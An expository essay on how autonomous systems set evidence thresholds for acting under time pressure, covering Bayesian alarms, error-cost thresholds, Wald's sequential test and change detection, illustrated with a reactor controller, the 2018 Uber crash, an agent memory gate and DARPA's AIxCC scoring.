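# Sufficient evidence or full validation: how autonomous systems decide when to act under time pressure

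## Acting on enough evidence or waiting for full validation

An autonomous system selects its actions from sensor data while it runs, and its designers must decide how much evidence it should require before it acts when time is short. A controller that can shut down a chemical reactor on its own is a simple example. Many reactions give off heat. If the heat builds up faster than the cooling removes it, the reaction speeds up, releases still more heat, and can burst the vessel, which engineers call a runaway. When a sensor signals a runaway, the controller can shut the reactor down at once or check further first. Shutting down at once may ruin a healthy batch, but checking further may use up the minutes in which a shutdown would still have helped. Designers of driverless cars, collision warnings and network intrusion alarms have the same problem.

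### Two rules for when to act

Under the *sufficiency rule*, a system acts as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance, even if some checks remain undone. Under *full validation*, it acts only after passing every check its designers specified in advance. For the reactor, passing means that each check confirms the runaway.

A rocket launch comes close to full validation. NASA (2026) described how an automatic program, the ground launch sequencer, runs the last ten minutes before the launch of the crewed Moon mission Artemis II. It pressurises the tanks, hands control to the onboard systems and performs final health checks across thousands of sensors. NASA's full countdown list starts more than 45 hours before launch and includes a formal "go" or "no-go" before anyone begins to fill the tanks. According to *NASA Artemis II* (2026), a guide to the countdown by the Florida television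 station Local 10, any problem that stops the clock after the handover to the automated sequencer ends the attempt for that day. NASA can accept such a strict rule because staying on the pad usually means a day's delay, while launching with a fault can kill people. With the reactor, by contrast, doing nothing is the dangerous option whenever the runaway is real.

Even a list with thousands of entries covers only the faults its writers thought of, and it relies on sensors that can be wrong, so completing it shows only that each named check gave the required result. More generally, Rakow (2022) argues in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* that a highly autonomous system can never be sure of its current state, because its data are often incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and so it has to treat several versions of the situation as possible. A longer list may rule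 out some of these versions, but it does not leave only one. Neither rule therefore provides certainty, and they differ in whether checking ends when the list is complete or when the evidence is strong enough.

Much of the information a system could gather does not affect what it should do. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of a driverless car near a pedestrian crossing, which has to slow down if people want to cross, regardless of how many there are or what colour their shirts are. The paper also gives a harder case, in which a car cannot find out whether the road ahead is slippery but still has to choose a speed, because it cannot simply stop where it is.

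The sufficiency rule's threshold has to be set before the evidence comes in, because a threshold chosen afterward can be adjusted to justify whatever the system was about to do. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for heads of public agencies, similarly recommends that leaders write down the minimum they need to know before making a decision, such as the answer to one key question or to three-quarters of a list of questions. Leaders who wait for perfect information can pass the point of no return without noticing, so they end up deciding by default not to act.

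Engineers also use the word "validation" for testing a whole system before release, to establish whether its controller decides well enough, across the situations it is likely to meet, to go into service. Here, validation means checking a single decision in operation, such as whether a reactor is running away now. A manufacturer that weighs more testing against an earlier sale faces a similar trade-off, but over months, and people make the choice. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, argues that normal testing cannot possibly cover every decision context that an autonomous system could face. Some decisions in service will therefore fall outside anything the testers tried, and certification at release cannot settle them.

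### False alarm, miss and delay

The choice involves three risks. A *false alarm* means acting when there was no danger, as when the controller shuts down a healthy reactor. A *miss* means failing to act when the danger was real. *Delay* is easier to overlook because it need not involve a mistaken judgement. A controller can correctly conclude that a runaway is under way, but do so too late.

Reducing one of these risks tends to increase another. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved all three within a few seconds. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with its automated driving system on, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report describes a software feature called action suppression. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it verified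 the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took control. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

On the night of the crash, the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second pause followed, and with 0.2 seconds left the system began gradually slowing the car from about 40 miles per hour.

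The pause alone did not decide the outcome. When it began, braking within the system's limits could no longer have prevented the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB also faulted the company's oversight of its operators. Still, the pause guarded against false alarms by delaying action, and the design relied on the operator to handle misses and the delay without alerting them when the pause started.

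### Why one alarm is usually false

Some invented figures make the reactor example more exact. A runaway is under way in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The sensor catches 99% of runaways and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. Each reading takes one minute. About ten out of every eleven alarms are false, even though most people would call this a very good sensor.

A million checks include 1,000 runaways, and the sensor catches 990 of them. The other 999,000 checks are normal, but 1% of those, or 9,990, also set off an alarm. Of the 10,980 alarms, only 990, or 9%, are real. Most alarms are false because normal checks are so much more common than runaways that even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

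Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easy to repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out a version for odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

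The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. For an alarm from the reactor's sensor, it is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Before any reading, the odds of a runaway are 1 to 999. One alarm multiplies them by 99, giving 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. As a probability, this is 99 / (99 + 999), again 9%. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability of danger given the evidence so far. A second and a third alarm would each multiply the odds by 99 again.

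| Alarms in a row | Minutes spent | Runaways that give this result (of 1,000) | Normal checks that give it (of 999,000) | Odds of a runaway | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 990 | 9,990 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 2 | 980 | about 100 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 970 | about 1 | about 970 to 1 | 99.9% |

The multiplication is valid only if the readings are independent, meaning that the cause of one false alarm does not make the next one more likely.

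A controller that acts on the first alarm shuts down about ten healthy reactors for every runaway it stops. If it waits for a second alarm, it shuts down about one healthy reactor for every ten runaways. Waiting takes a minute, and if the runaway is real, the reactor heats up during that minute. Requiring more alarms also increases the number of missed runaways. Of 1,000 runaways, 10 fail to set off the first alarm, 20 fail to produce two alarms in a row and 30 fail to produce three. A quiet reading is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.99, or 1/99, so it exactly cancels one alarm and returns the probability of a runaway to 0.1%. When readings conflict, a controller could take more of them, which would reduce misses but add delay.

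A 9% chance of a runaway may still be enough for a controller to act on. The threshold for acting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

People tend to ignore a danger's *base rate*, which is its frequency before any evidence is considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* describes a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use the drug. Someone who tests positive has only a 23% chance of being a user. The supplement attributes the usual mistake to confusing how much a result raises a probability with how high the probability is afterward. The reactor's first alarm is strong evidence because it makes a runaway ninety times more probable, but a runaway is still improbable.

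*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) cites a question by Casscells and colleagues about a disease with the same base rate as the reactor example, 1 in 1,000, and a test with 5% false positives. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%. A known remedy for base rate neglect is to work with counts of cases, as in the million checks above, instead of percentages.

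*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows analytically that because collisions are so rare, most warnings are false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate, and drivers dislike false warnings. For the same reason, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful detector of computer intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the false alarm rates of machine-learning detectors were only nominally better than those of older methods. The collision-warning analysis and the reactor example both take the base rate as given, but designers often know it poorly for rare events. If runaways really occurred in 1 of 10,000 checks, two alarms would raise the probability of a runaway to about 50%, rather than 91%.

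### Evidence that goes out of date

So far the calculation has assumed that the reactor's state stays constant while the readings come in, but real processes change. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, Jones notes that an early warning gives the driver more time but is more often unnecessary. An unnecessary warning can result from a sensor error or from a real hazard that later goes away.

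In *Predictive sufficiency and the use of stored internal state*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1994) analysed how evidence ages. There is always a delay between sensing and acting, so a system that acts on a reading is in effect predicting that nothing important will change in the meantime. An observation supports that prediction only for a limited time, which they call its interval of predictive sufficiency.

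Their example is a vehicle at a traffic light. The vehicle needs at most three seconds to detect a green light and cross. It has no record of how long the light has been green, so in the worst case the light turns yellow at the moment of observation. Yellow always lasts at least five seconds, so the vehicle still has time to cross safely after detecting green. If it detects yellow, it should not start, because red may follow at once.

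The same reasoning determines how often a system has to check its surroundings. In a second example, a robot arm picks parts off a conveyor belt, where each part stays for at least ten seconds before the next one can push it off. Picking up a part takes three seconds, so the robot has to check the belt at intervals of less than seven seconds. Checking more often adds nothing to the guarantee. Musliner and colleagues criticize systems that simply react as fast as they can, because speed gives no guarantee without a known interval. Their own method depends on firm minimum durations, which traffic lights and conveyor belts have by design. A pedestrian or a chemical reaction may not have one, and the system then has only a probability that its last reading still holds.

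Full validation is exposed to this problem because it takes longest. Suppose a plant must run ten one-minute checks in sequence, and each result stays reliable for five minutes. By the time the tenth check passes, the first results have expired. Each condition held when it was checked, but the checks do not show that all ten ever held at once. The rules for Artemis II limit how long a countdown can be held. Local 10 reports that a hold of more than three minutes that begins between six minutes and ninety seconds before launch sends the clock back to the ten-minute mark. Going back would not help the plant, because the later results would expire while the controller repeated the early checks. Unless it could run several checks at once, it would never have ten current results at the same time.

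## How the costs of error set the threshold for action

After one alarm, the chance of a runaway in the reactor is 9%. Whether the controller should shut the reactor down depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The simplest case is a forced choice, in which the controller gets no further readings and must either shut the reactor down now or keep it running.

### The threshold for a forced choice

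Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured in units of the value of one batch. A needless shutdown ruins one batch, so F = 1. Suppose a miss costs as much as 19 ruined batches, so M = 19.

If p is the probability of a runaway, shutting down costs F with probability 1 − p, and running on costs M with probability p. The expected cost of each choice is the cost multiplied by its probability. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

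act when p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. For the reactor it is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, so a single alarm is enough to justify shutting down even though it is probably false. In a million checks, shutting down at every alarm ruins 9,990 healthy batches, while ignoring every alarm lets 990 runaways through, which costs as much as ruining 18,810 batches.

Both F and M are differences between two outcomes. M covers only the damage that a shutdown would have prevented. If a runaway costs 20 batches in all, and a timely shutdown still loses the batch in the vessel, M is 19. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit and harm of medical treatment in the same way. It gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does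 not. With M for B and F for H, this is the reactor's formula, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F.

The medical threshold model dates from the 1970s, but the idea behind it is older. According to *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025), in 1884 Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts by weighing the gain from correct predictions against the loss from false ones.

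### Testing again before acting

Most systems can also gather more evidence before acting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a doctor should do so. If the probability of disease is below a *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

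de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain why the limits lie where they do. At the testing threshold, a positive result would raise the probability of disease exactly to the action threshold. At the test-treatment threshold, a negative result would lower it exactly to the action threshold. Outside this range no result could change the decision, so even a free test would be worthless.

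The formulas that Böttcher and Felder give also include the cost of the test, here called c. If a test detects a share d of real dangers and gives a false alarm in a share a of normal cases, then:

testing threshold = (a × F + c) / (a × F + d × M)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − a) × F − c) / ((1 − a) × F + (1 − d) × M)

For the reactor's sensor, d is 0.99 and a is 0.01. The table shows the result for different prices of one more reading.

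| Cost of one more reading (in batches) | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Best choice after one alarm (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 84% | Take another reading |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 75% | Take another reading |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 42% | Take another reading |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 7.6% | Shut down at once |

One alarm justifies a shutdown if the controller has to choose immediately. If it can take another reading at a loss of less than about 0.88 of a batch, it should do that first. These figures assume that the loss from a reading is the same whether or not the danger is real. In a reactor, the main drawback of a reading is a minute's delay, which does most of its harm when the runaway is real, so a fixed loss is only a rough approximation.

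In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied the same reasoning to software that can act, ask or do nothing. His program, LookOut, read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and draft an appointment. If the user doesn't want help, a question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but if the user does want help, asking first is slightly worse than just helping. The program therefore had one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

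Suppose an unwanted appointment costs 10, a failure to help costs 8 and any question costs 1. If the program can only act or do nothing, it should act when the probability that the user wants help is above 56%. If it can also ask, it should do nothing below 12.5%, ask between 12.5% and 90%, and act above 90%. Adding a low-cost question makes the program both more cautious about acting and less likely to ignore a user who wants help. Horvitz also let the thresholds change with the situation, so the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work and falls when the user is in a hurry.

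### A rule for acting on stored memories

A language-model agent, which acts through software tools, may rely on facts it stored weeks earlier. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address saved sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. An agent can reasonably use the address to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it using a score based on the memory alone.

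Their rule allows the agent to proceed only if three conditions hold:

- The expected loss from proceeding is no higher than a set limit.
- The probability of a loss larger than that limit is itself below a second limit.
- The expected loss is no higher than the cost of abstaining, meaning not taking the action.

The second condition matters because an average can hide a small chance of a large loss. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a loss of 40 and otherwise causes no loss. Its expected loss is 0.4, which is below a limit of 0.5. But if the agent may accept no more than a 0.5% chance of a loss above 0.5, it is still not allowed to act.

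The agent can also check before deciding. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simpler version without the two limits, that as the stakes rise, the best response to the same memory can change from proceeding to checking, and then to abstaining without a check. For example, suppose an address has a 28% chance of being wrong, a check is right 90% of the time, abstaining costs 1 and checking costs 0.05. The agent should proceed if a wrong delivery costs less than about 1.5, check if it costs between 1.5 and 22, and abstain above that. At the highest stakes, checking is not worthwhile because even a confirming answer would leave too much doubt to proceed.

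In a simulated test environment, the gate allowed every safe action and no harmful ones. Always proceeding caused harm in 67% of cases, and running every available check still led to harm in 24%, partly because some facts had no check and some checks were unreliable. When Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the possible loss, the gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. The gate did less well in a second environment. Harmful actions still occurred in 8% of cases, compared with 19% without the gate, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The harm rates cover only the consequences the simulators score.

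The rule assigns a fixed cost to abstaining, which suits a delivery that can wait. It would need to be changed for the reactor, where the cost of doing nothing depends on whether a runaway reaction is under way.

### How designers choose the numbers

One way to choose a threshold is to estimate both costs and apply the formula. Experts who do this often arrive at a very different figure from the one they would choose by judgement. For tuberculosis of the lungs, de Rooij and colleagues found calculated treatment thresholds of 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that a missed case is 39 times as bad as a needless treatment, while one of 25% implies that it is only three times as bad.

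The doctors' estimates of the individual risks do not seem to explain the gap, because thresholds calculated from those estimates were also low. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and the doctors' expected regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the doctors gave by intuition.

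A second way to set the threshold doesn't require putting a cost on each error. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to cap one error rate and then make the other as low as possible. An engineer might, for example, allow false alarms in at most 1% of normal checks and look for the rule that misses the fewest runaways within that cap. The best rule is to act when the likelihood ratio passes a cut-off. The cost formula also gives a cut-off for this ratio. For the reactor, the formula's cut-off is 999 / 19, or about 53, and one alarm exceeds it with a ratio of 99.

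The approach needs no base rate, which is an advantage when nobody knows how often runaways occur. The cap still implies an assumption about the relative costs of misses and false alarms. Acting on every alarm stays within the 1% cap, but if runaways occur in 1 of 1,000 checks, it makes sense only when a miss costs at least 10 times as much as a false alarm. If they occur in 1 of 10,000, the same rule makes sense only when a miss costs at least 101 times as much.

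### Prices for lateness and error in a contest

A third way is to take the figures from an outside body, such as a regulator or a contest organiser. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, calls it the largest competition to date for building fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws.

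DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) put a price on both late and inaccurate submissions. A system earned 2 points for an input that made the software crash and so proved a flaw, 6 points for a working patch, and 1 point for judging correctly whether a report of a flaw was right. Each award had a time multiplier. For proofs and patches it was:

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

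The multiplier fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline, and the organisers rejected anything later. They then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. A system kept 94% of its points if half its submissions were wrong, 68% if three-quarters were wrong, and 34% if nine-tenths were wrong.

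Suppose a system has ten correct patches, each worth the full 6 points, and no errors. A wrong eleventh patch would lower its 60-point score by about 0.004 points, while a correct one would add 6. By the threshold formula, submitting a doubtful patch would therefore raise the expected score if its probability of being correct were above about 0.07%. If the system already had ten inaccurate submissions, another wrong patch would lower its score by 0.77 points and a correct one would add 6.36, so the threshold would be about 11%. Holding a patch back for a tenth of the available time would lose 0.3 points, roughly seventy times the loss from the first error.

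DARPA more heavily penalized incorrect claims about how findings fitted together. A system could pair a proof with the patch that repaired the same flaw. A correct pairing earned up to 4 points and an incorrect one lost the same amount. Ignoring the accuracy multiplier, a system could therefore expect to gain from submitting a pairing only if it was more than 50% likely to be correct.

The accuracy multiplier was meant to encourage accuracy and cancel any gain from guessing in bulk, which helps explain why an occasional mistake barely lowered the score. A patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests did not lower the multiplier, because programmers normally revise patches after such tests. In the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. We cannot tell from these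 results how much the scoring influenced the systems. Wrong patches in the contest did not damage any software in use, so a system that installs its own patches would need a larger penalty for errors.

### Harms that are hard to price

Mistakes in a contest are easy to compare because only points are at stake. A reactor explosion may kill people, and many would deny that any number of ruined batches is as bad as a death. Horvitz's paper points out that designers or users can set a threshold directly, without assigning a value to each outcome, but the threshold still implies an assumption about how good or bad each outcome is. For a forced choice, a threshold t implies that M / F = (1 − t) / t, where M is the harm from failing to act when action is needed and F is the harm from acting needlessly. A manager who sets the threshold at 10% therefore treats an explosion as nine times as bad as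 a ruined batch, even if the manager refuses to compare the two.

The arithmetic is correct, but the implied ratio may not be the reason for the choice. A doctor who waits for a 25% probability of tuberculosis may believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. That is a moral view about actions, and the ratio of three to one only describes its effect in this case. A cap on an error rate also does not imply one fixed ratio, as the reactor's 1% cap shows. The reply is right, however, that a system still trades one harm against another when the costs are unstated.

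In many cases, designers can also manage without an exact cost ratio. Böttcher and Felder describe decision-curve analysis, a method Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for finding the range of cost ratios over which a test is useful. If the controller must choose after one reading, shutting down after an alarm and running on after a quiet reading has the lowest expected cost for any M between about 10 and about 98,900. People who disagree about whether an explosion is as bad as 100 ruined batches or 10,000 can therefore still agree on how the controller should behave.

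A wide range helps less when the costs fall on different people. Suppose a missed runaway does 19 batches' worth of damage, 7 to the plant's owner and 12 to the neighbours. An owner who counts only the plant's losses would set the threshold at 1 / (1 + 7), or 12.5%, and the controller would ignore a single alarm. If the owner also counted the neighbours' losses, the threshold would return to 5% and the controller would act.

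In medicine, the person at risk can often help set the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how bad the patient considers the harm of treatment compared with that of the disease, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold in their version. The plant's neighbours have no such say unless the owner or a regulator gives them one. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers who set losses by hand document them and have them audited, because a wrong figure moves the boundary between proceeding and declining without anyone noticing. The implied ratio is most useful here, because neighbours who know that the threshold is 12.5% can work out that the owner treats a missed runaway as only seven times as bad as a ruined batch, and can object.

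### When a miss is given an enormous cost

One response to a possible catastrophe is to make M very large. The table shows how this affects the reactor's controller if it has to choose at once and F is still 1.

| M | Action threshold | Weakest evidence on which the controller shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Two alarms in a row (91%) |
| 19 | 5% | One alarm (9%) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | No reading at all (0.1%) |
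| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | One quiet reading (0.001%) |

Once M is above 999, the base rate alone justifies a shutdown. At 1,000,000, the controller shuts down even after a reading that points to safety, so it has no reason to take just one reading, even a free one. It would keep the reactor running after two such readings in a row. If M were infinite, no number of them would be enough to prevent a shutdown, because the probability of a runaway never reaches zero.

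A threshold this low can still be reasonable when the system applies it to a few cases that are already suspicious. De Rooij and colleagues report a survey of doctors in South Africa whose answers implied a threshold near 0% for unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain. For stable inpatients with possible tuberculosis elsewhere in the body, the threshold was about 80%. The near-zero threshold does not lead to treating everyone because it applies only to people who are already gravely ill, whereas the reactor's controller applies its threshold to every routine check.

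If the owners believe that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a lost batch and have no better sensor, the calculation may be a reason not to run the reactor at all. The calculation also assumes that a shutdown can never cost more than one batch. If a shutdown could itself be ruinous, F would be enormous too, and raising M would no longer determine the choice. In the memory gate, the danger comes from acting, so very high stakes have the opposite effect, and an agent with an imperfect check ends up doing nothing.

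## Collecting evidence until it is enough

The testing thresholds in the previous section determine whether one more reading is worth taking. A controller can usually take a series of readings, so it needs a rule for when to stop. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), the statistician Abraham Wald devised such a rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in April 1943. A *sequential test* is any procedure that decides after each observation whether to stop or observe again. A fixed-length test takes a set number of readings, however clear the early ones are.

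### How Wald's test works

The test compares two hypotheses, here "the reactor is running away" and "the reactor is normal". The controller keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a reading and multiply the running ratio by that reading's likelihood ratio.
2. If the result is at or above an upper bound A, stop and shut the reactor down. If it is at or below a lower bound B, stop and treat the reactor as normal.
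3. Otherwise, take another reading.

The designer chooses a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate b, and these give the approximate bounds:

A = (1 − b) / a

B = b / (1 − a)

The share of runs that end at the upper bound, A, is 1 − b when the runaway is real and a when the reactor is normal. Each of these runs is at least A times as probable in a runaway as in a normal reactor, so 1 − b must be at least A × a. The same argument applied to the misses gives B.

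The bounds are approximate because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots them. This tends to make the real error rates lower than the chosen ones, though they can also be slightly higher. If both chosen rates are 1%, neither real rate can exceed 1.01%.

For error rates of 1%, the bounds are 99 and 1/99. A single alarm from the reactor's sensor has a likelihood ratio of 99, so the test would stop after one reading. The method is more useful when each reading provides only weak evidence.

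### A sensor that is right 70% of the time

Suppose the plant has a cheaper sensor, which gives an alarm in 70% of readings during a runaway and in 30% of readings otherwise. An alarm now multiplies the running ratio by 7/3, and a quiet reading multiplies it by 3/7. One alarm and one quiet reading cancel out, so the controller only has to track the difference between the two counts. A lead of five alarms gives a ratio of 69, which is below the threshold of 99, and a lead of six gives 161. The controller therefore stops when either kind of reading leads by six.

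*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives formulas for the error rate and average length of such a test. For this sensor, these formulas produce the following figures.

| Lead at which the test stops | Likelihood ratio of an alarm lead | Error rate, for misses and false alarms alike | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
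| 1 | 2.3 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 16% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 30 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 69 | 1.4% | 12.1 |
| 6 | 161 | 0.6% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 377 | 0.3% | 17.4 |

A fixed-length test that decides by majority needs 31 readings to bring its error rate below 1%, and about 37 to match the 0.6% error rate of Wald's sequential test. Wald's test needs about 15 on average because it stops once the answer is clear. About 12% of its runs end after six readings.

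The saving is an average, and individual runs can be long. About one run in 20 is still undecided after 30 readings, and about one in 200 after 50. The controller can't predict at the start how long a run will take. If there is a deadline, the controller needs a rule for runs that would otherwise reach the deadline undecided, such as bounds that move closer together as time runs out.

Beyond a lead of two, each extra step in the lead cuts the error rate by more than half and takes about three more readings. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many readings it is worth taking to avoid one error. Pabbaraju and colleagues prove that, whatever that number is, some lead minimises the combined loss from errors and readings, provided that the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and both errors are equally bad. With this sensor, a lead of six is best if avoiding one error is worth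 roughly 330 to 740 readings.

These conditions do not hold for the reactor, where runaways are rare and a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. At the reactor's base rate, a lead of five alarms raises the probability of a runaway to only 6.5%, and a lead of six raises it to only 14%, but both are above the 5% action threshold. A designer can include the base rate by starting the running ratio at the prior odds, 1 to 999, instead of at 1, and choosing the bounds to suit the costs.

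### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald's own argument for the efficiency of his test ignored overshoot, but he and Jacob Wolfowitz gave a full proof in 1948. If another test, sequential or fixed in length, has error rates no higher than the actual error rates of a sequential probability ratio test, it needs at least as many readings on average, both when the danger is real and when it is not. A designer therefore does not have to trade speed in one case for speed in the other.

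The theorem assumes that there are exactly two hypotheses and that each one fixes the probability of every possible reading. It also assumes that the readings are independent and keep the same probabilities throughout. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that the proof fails without this last condition. In 1981 Tze Leung Lai proved a weaker result for readings that depend on one another or change in character. As the permitted error rates approach zero, the percentage by which the average length of Wald's test exceeds the shortest possible also approaches zero, provided that the average evidence per reading settles down quickly enough. Lai's result does not show how far the test is from the best at an error rate of 1%. The designer must also know the true pattern of dependence, because the controller needs it to calculate its ratio.

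Minimising the average number of readings also does not necessarily minimise harm. In the theorem, every reading carries the same penalty, but a minute's wait late in a runaway may do far more damage than one at the beginning.

A system may not be able to stop and decide after every reading, for example because its data arrive in batches. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe Gary Lorden's 1983 finding that, for very small error rates, three batches are enough to match Wald's test in the general case, and two are enough in a symmetric case such as the 70% sensor. The first batch is slightly larger than the average length of Wald's test and is usually enough to reach a decision. The later batches are for runs that remain unclear. Full validation resembles a single large batch, so a system that pauses only once or twice to check whether it has enough evidence might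 still save much of the time that a sequential test saves.

### Detecting a change at an unknown moment

Wald's test assumes that the reactor is either running away or normal for the whole series of readings. In practice, a controller watches a healthy reactor for weeks, and a runaway may begin at any moment. If the controller never reset the running ratio, quiet readings from the healthy period would offset later alarms. After 1,000 normal readings from the 70% sensor, quiet readings outnumber alarms by about 400. If a runaway began then, the controller would need about 1,000 more readings before alarms outnumbered quiet readings by six.

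The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, avoids this problem by never letting the score fall below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + logarithm of the reading's likelihood ratio)

The controller raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With the 70% sensor, it can add one point for each sensor alarm and subtract one for each quiet reading, never going below zero. The score then stays near zero during quiet weeks and starts to rise as soon as a runaway begins.

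A controller that runs this test for long enough is certain to give a false alarm, even if nothing changes. Designers therefore set the average number of readings between false alarms rather than the probability of one. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of noisy measurements whose average rises at reading 500 by a tenth of the usual spread, which is too little to see on a graph. The test detected the change 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but gave a false alarm at reading 112 with a threshold of 1.

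In 1971 Lorden found how the delay grows when the permitted false alarms become very rare. To a first approximation, the smallest achievable delay is:

delay = ln(average readings between false alarms) / D

Here ln is the natural logarithm and D is the average amount by which one reading raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio once the danger is real. The delay is for the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment after the least helpful readings. Lorden showed that Page's test achieves this delay to the same approximation, and later work found that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal by his criterion.

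For the 70% sensor, D is 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. For the original 99% sensor it is about 4.5.

| Average readings between false alarms | Delay with the 70% sensor, by the formula | Delay with the 70% sensor, exact for Page's test | Delay with the 99% sensor, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 23 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 41 | 36 | 3 |

At one reading a minute, the first row allows a false alarm about once a week and the second about once in two years. By the formula, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about 14 minutes to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. With the 99% sensor, the controller could have one false alarm in two years and still detect a runaway in three minutes. If 27 minutes is too long for the reactor, the plant's owner would have to accept many more false alarms to shorten the delay much,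 and may do better to buy the 99% sensor.

The exact figures are lower than the formula's because the formula describes the limit of very rare false alarms and leaves out a constant. The whole-number thresholds, 10 and 15 points, are also slightly stricter than they need to be.

### When the hypotheses are wrong

These error rates all depend on the likelihood ratios being correct. Suppose the designer believes that the cheap sensor is right 70% of the time, but in use it is right only 60% of the time. A test that stops at a lead of six then has an error rate of 8% instead of 0.6%, and takes 25 readings on average instead of 15. The controller can't detect this from a single run, because it stops at a lead of six in either case.

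Dependence between readings causes a similar error, which a later section covers. In the extreme case where the sensor sends every reading twice, a lead of six is equivalent to a lead of only three independent readings, and the error rate is 7%.

The reactor may also be in a state that neither hypothesis describes. A partly blocked cooling pipe, for example, might produce alarms in half of all readings. Wald's test would then take 36 readings on average, compared with 31 for a fixed-length test, and would be equally likely to end with a shutdown or an all-clear. Either way, the controller would still report a nominal error rate of 1%. A sensor stuck on "quiet" is worse, because the test reaches its lower bound after six readings and the controller treats the reactor as normal, whatever its temperature.

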